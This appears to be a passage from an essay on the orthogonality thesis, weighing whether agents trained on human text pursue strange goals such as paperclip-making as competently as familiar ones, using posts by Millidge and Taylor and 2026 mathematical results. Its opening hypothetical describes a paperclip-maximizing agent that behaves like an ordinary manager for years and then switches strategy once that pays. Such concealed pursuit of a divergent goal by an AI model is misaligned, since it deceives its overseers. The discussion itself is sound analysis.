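Suppose a factory has a tonne of wire, enough for a million one-gram clips or two million half-gram clips that are too weak to hold paper. An ordinary manager makes the stronger clips because customers won't buy the others. An agent whose only goal is more clips should prefer the weak ones, unless it needs the income to buy more wire. It might behave like an ordinary manager for years, then switch to weak clips when selling no longer helps. If it learned its habits from human managers, it might miss the right moment to switch or never consider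 the weak clips at all.

Some evidence supports this worry. In Alam's board games, models often picked the usual winner after the winning condition was reversed, and DeepSeek R1 probably kept defecting after the payoffs began to favour cooperation. However, models have also followed reversed labels when they had enough examples, so they don't always fall back on familiar standards.

An agent can also make the strange standard explicit by estimating how many paperclips each option would produce and picking the option with the highest number. Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital article that which option produces the most paperclips is a question of fact, which an agent can answer without any view about whether paperclips are worth having. For the factory, answering it takes forecasting and arithmetic, which are familiar tasks. The coding agents that wrote Python to generate Brainfuck similarly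 turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

An agent can explicitly compare only the options it thinks of, and no agent can think of every possible plan. It therefore relies on a sense of which options deserve attention, and a model trained on human text gets that sense from people with human objectives. The counter-reply is most convincing on this point. It gives a reason to expect some loss of competence on unusual goals, but the size of the loss depends on how often people with ordinary goals would overlook the best option.

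### Millidge on the price of flexibility

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, AI researcher Beren Millidge explains why a system might rely on such habits. The post is about whether one system can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running, which Millidge distinguishes from whether developers could build a system for any goal.

A fully flexible agent has a model of the world, a planner and a separate measure of success. It predicts the outcome of each action and chooses the action a with the highest score, u(T_w(x, a)) in the earlier notation, so replacing the objective u requires no other changes. But this takes a lot of computation. Ten options at each of six stages give a million plans to compare.

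Training a *policy*, which goes straight from a situation to an action, takes less computation. But training builds the objective into the policy, so there is no separate u to replace, and a policy that works well for one objective may work badly for another. Some systems also learn only the facts about the world that matter for their reward, so they can't recover the rest when the objective changes. Millidge concludes that full flexibility is one end of a trade-off, and that the important question is how steeply the penalty for flexibility rises as systems become more capable.

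Readers objected that the orthogonality thesis is mainly about what developers could build, not whether a finished system can change goals. Millidge accepted the point and suggested that "well factoredness" might be a better name for the property in question. Another reader replied that, under the thesis, goals and intelligence can vary independently but don't have to. These replies defend this weak version of the thesis but don't address the argument that a system trained for one purpose will be worse at others.

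Another reply on the same page, more relevant to language models, is that models trained on broad data may be able to pursue any goal that is plausible given that data, which covers most goals a person might have. This fits the evidence fairly well. Predicting all kinds of text requires knowledge that is useful for many goals, so a language model should be more flexible than a system trained to win one game. But the reply does not cover goals that no person would plausibly have.

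### Taylor on goals that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the strong claim for other reasons. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

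One of Taylor's arguments is that some combinations of intelligence and values are unnatural because intelligence affects how consistent an agent can be. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up back where it started, with less money. Highly intelligent agents should tend to avoid such traps, while less intelligent ones can't do enough computation to keep all their beliefs and preferences consistent. This is a good objection to treating intelligence and values as completely independent, but it limits the form of a goal more than its content, since an agent can want paperclips as consistently as it can want happiness.

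The argument from changing concepts has more force against strange goals. An agent has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and its picture of the world changes as it learns. If it starts describing the world as particles or fields, it has to decide which arrangements still count as paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry an old goal over into a new picture. If there isn't one, the strong claim may be false, because Yudkowsky accepts that special difficulties in continuing to pursue a goal would contradict it.

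Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can substitute for each other. An agent that doubles the weight it gives to certain possible worlds and halves the value of every outcome in them will make the same choices as before, because the product of weight and value stays the same in each world. Similarly, a player who defects in the altered Prisoner's Dilemma may still be pursuing the old payoffs, or may believe that the other player will cooperate less than a third of the time. Behaviour alone can't always show whether a model has failed to adopt an unusual goal or has adopted it and misjudged the situation.

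Taylor mostly accepts the alien-payment argument but points out that it replaces a strange goal with a strange belief, that aliens will pay for paperclips. A more intelligent person would keep revising that belief, along with their idea of what the aliens would count as a paperclip. On this view, the thought experiment doesn't show that a goal can stay fixed while intelligence grows.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that these complications change little in practice. Dai argued that it still matters which values superintelligent systems end up with, as long as those values could differ and only some of them match what people's values should be. Dai added that Yudkowsky and others had recognised similar complications early on. This is a fair reply about the practical stakes, but it does not answer Taylor's objection to the strong claim.

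None of the experiments on changed rules tests Taylor's view directly. They measure how well a model follows a new instruction, not whether its goals change as it becomes more capable. Taylor presents the guess about how closely values follow intelligence as an intuition, and leaves open even how to frame the question.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, builds on Taylor's argument. It accepts that strange minds are possible but argues that an agent with a simple goal like making paperclips has to keep translating an everyday concept into its improved picture of the world. Agents that value intelligence itself would, it argues, avoid this work and win in competition. The post doesn't estimate how much effort the translation takes, and it could be tiny compared with the effort of running factories. A commenter also pointed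 out that ants are very successful without being very intelligent. Even if the argument is right about which agents would win, the strong claim is about which agents someone could build.

### The mathematics of 2026

Some mathematical results from 2026 seem at first to refute the idea that competence depends on familiar tasks. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. A language model also found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, an object that, according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had sought since 1947.

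In September, OpenAI's AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down, because a smooth fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 agents worked on the proof under the direction of mathematicians. The effort began a week before the announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that writing the proof in the checking language Lean and verifying it took a further 17 hours.

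In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 17-million-line Lean proof that independent mathematicians verified with several proof checkers. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

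These results rule out a simple version of the view that models only recite. Nobody had published a solution to any of these problems, so the models couldn't have memorised one. The amount of human guidance varied, but the models clearly contributed new mathematics.

However, the rules and the objective were both familiar. The models used standard definitions and ordinary logic to try to prove or disprove a statement, as many papers and textbooks do. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the models received a new and very hard input x, while the world w and the measure of success u stayed the same. The results therefore show great competence on new problems within a familiar practice, which is different from competence at an unusual goal.

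The Erdős result is relevant in another way, because the model took an unusual route. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, mathematicians said that people had mostly tried to prove the conjecture. The few who looked for a counterexample would probably not have followed such a long and tedious path without some sign that it would work. So a model can at least sometimes find and complete steps that people would avoid. This weakens the worry that a model trained on human text will consider only the options people usually choose, though this model still judged its progress by a familiar standard.

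A closer test would keep the mathematics equally difficult but change the goal or the rules. For example, researchers could ask models for the longest proof with no redundant step, or for proofs in an invented logic. Success would show that some of this competence extends to unusual objectives or rules, but failure would be harder to interpret because such problems might be more difficult in themselves.

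### A permanent limit or an added cost

Extra computation or training may close a competence gap, or no amount of effort may be enough. In the first case, if a system needs C units of computation to reach some level of success at a usual goal, it needs kC units to reach the same level at an equally difficult unusual goal, and k measures how much more computation the unusual goal requires. In the second case, the system can't reach that level at the unusual goal with any amount of computation.

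An agent can sometimes make up for a lower success rate on rare steps by making more attempts. In the earlier project with 20 rare steps, the agent succeeded at each step 90% of the time and completed the project 12% of the time. If it can recognise a failed step and make one more independent attempt, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%. It then completes the project 82% of the time, as it would with familiar steps and no second attempts. It needs about 22 attempts instead of 20, so k is only about 1.1. Extra attempts won't help if the agent doesn't notice the failure or keeps making the same mistake.

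Most of the evidence suggests that newer models can do unfamiliar tasks but need more work to do them. OpenAI's o1 used more tokens on some rare tasks, and the strongest coding agents had to build tools before they could write working Brainfuck programs. But these results come from tasks with changed rules, so they can't be used to estimate k for a strange goal. They also don't rule out a limit on what models can do when feedback is poor. Even the leading models of 2026 never recovered an altered scientific law from four measurements, although the measurements may not have been sufficient.

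The strong claim implies that k can be close to 1 for the best possible design. If Yudkowsky's 95% standard refers to computation, k could be at most about 1.05. A language model with a much larger k would be evidence against the claim that systems trained on human text pursue all goals equally well. It would not refute the strong claim, because another design, or the same design with different training, might do better.

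It also matters whether the agent needs extra computation once or at every decision. If adapting to a goal takes F units of computation at the start and v extra units per decision, the average extra computation per decision over N decisions is F/N + v. The first term shrinks as N grows. Claude Opus 4.6 did this kind of initial work when it built its Brainfuck library and then reused it for later problems. An agent that pursued paperclips for years could also train on its own experience, which would make paperclip decisions familiar and reduce v. The rarity of the goal in the original training text would then matter less over time.

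Such training needs a signal that shows whether the agent is doing well, and that signal is not always harder to get for strange goals. A camera can count paperclips, but it is much harder to measure whether people are living good lives. The Arbital article reports that Christiano takes seriously the possibility that powerful systems may be able to keep only some kinds of goals, perhaps those that depend directly on sensory data, though this is not his main expectation. In the discussion below the article, he considers a failure to keep human values much more likely than a failure to keep the goal of making paperclips.
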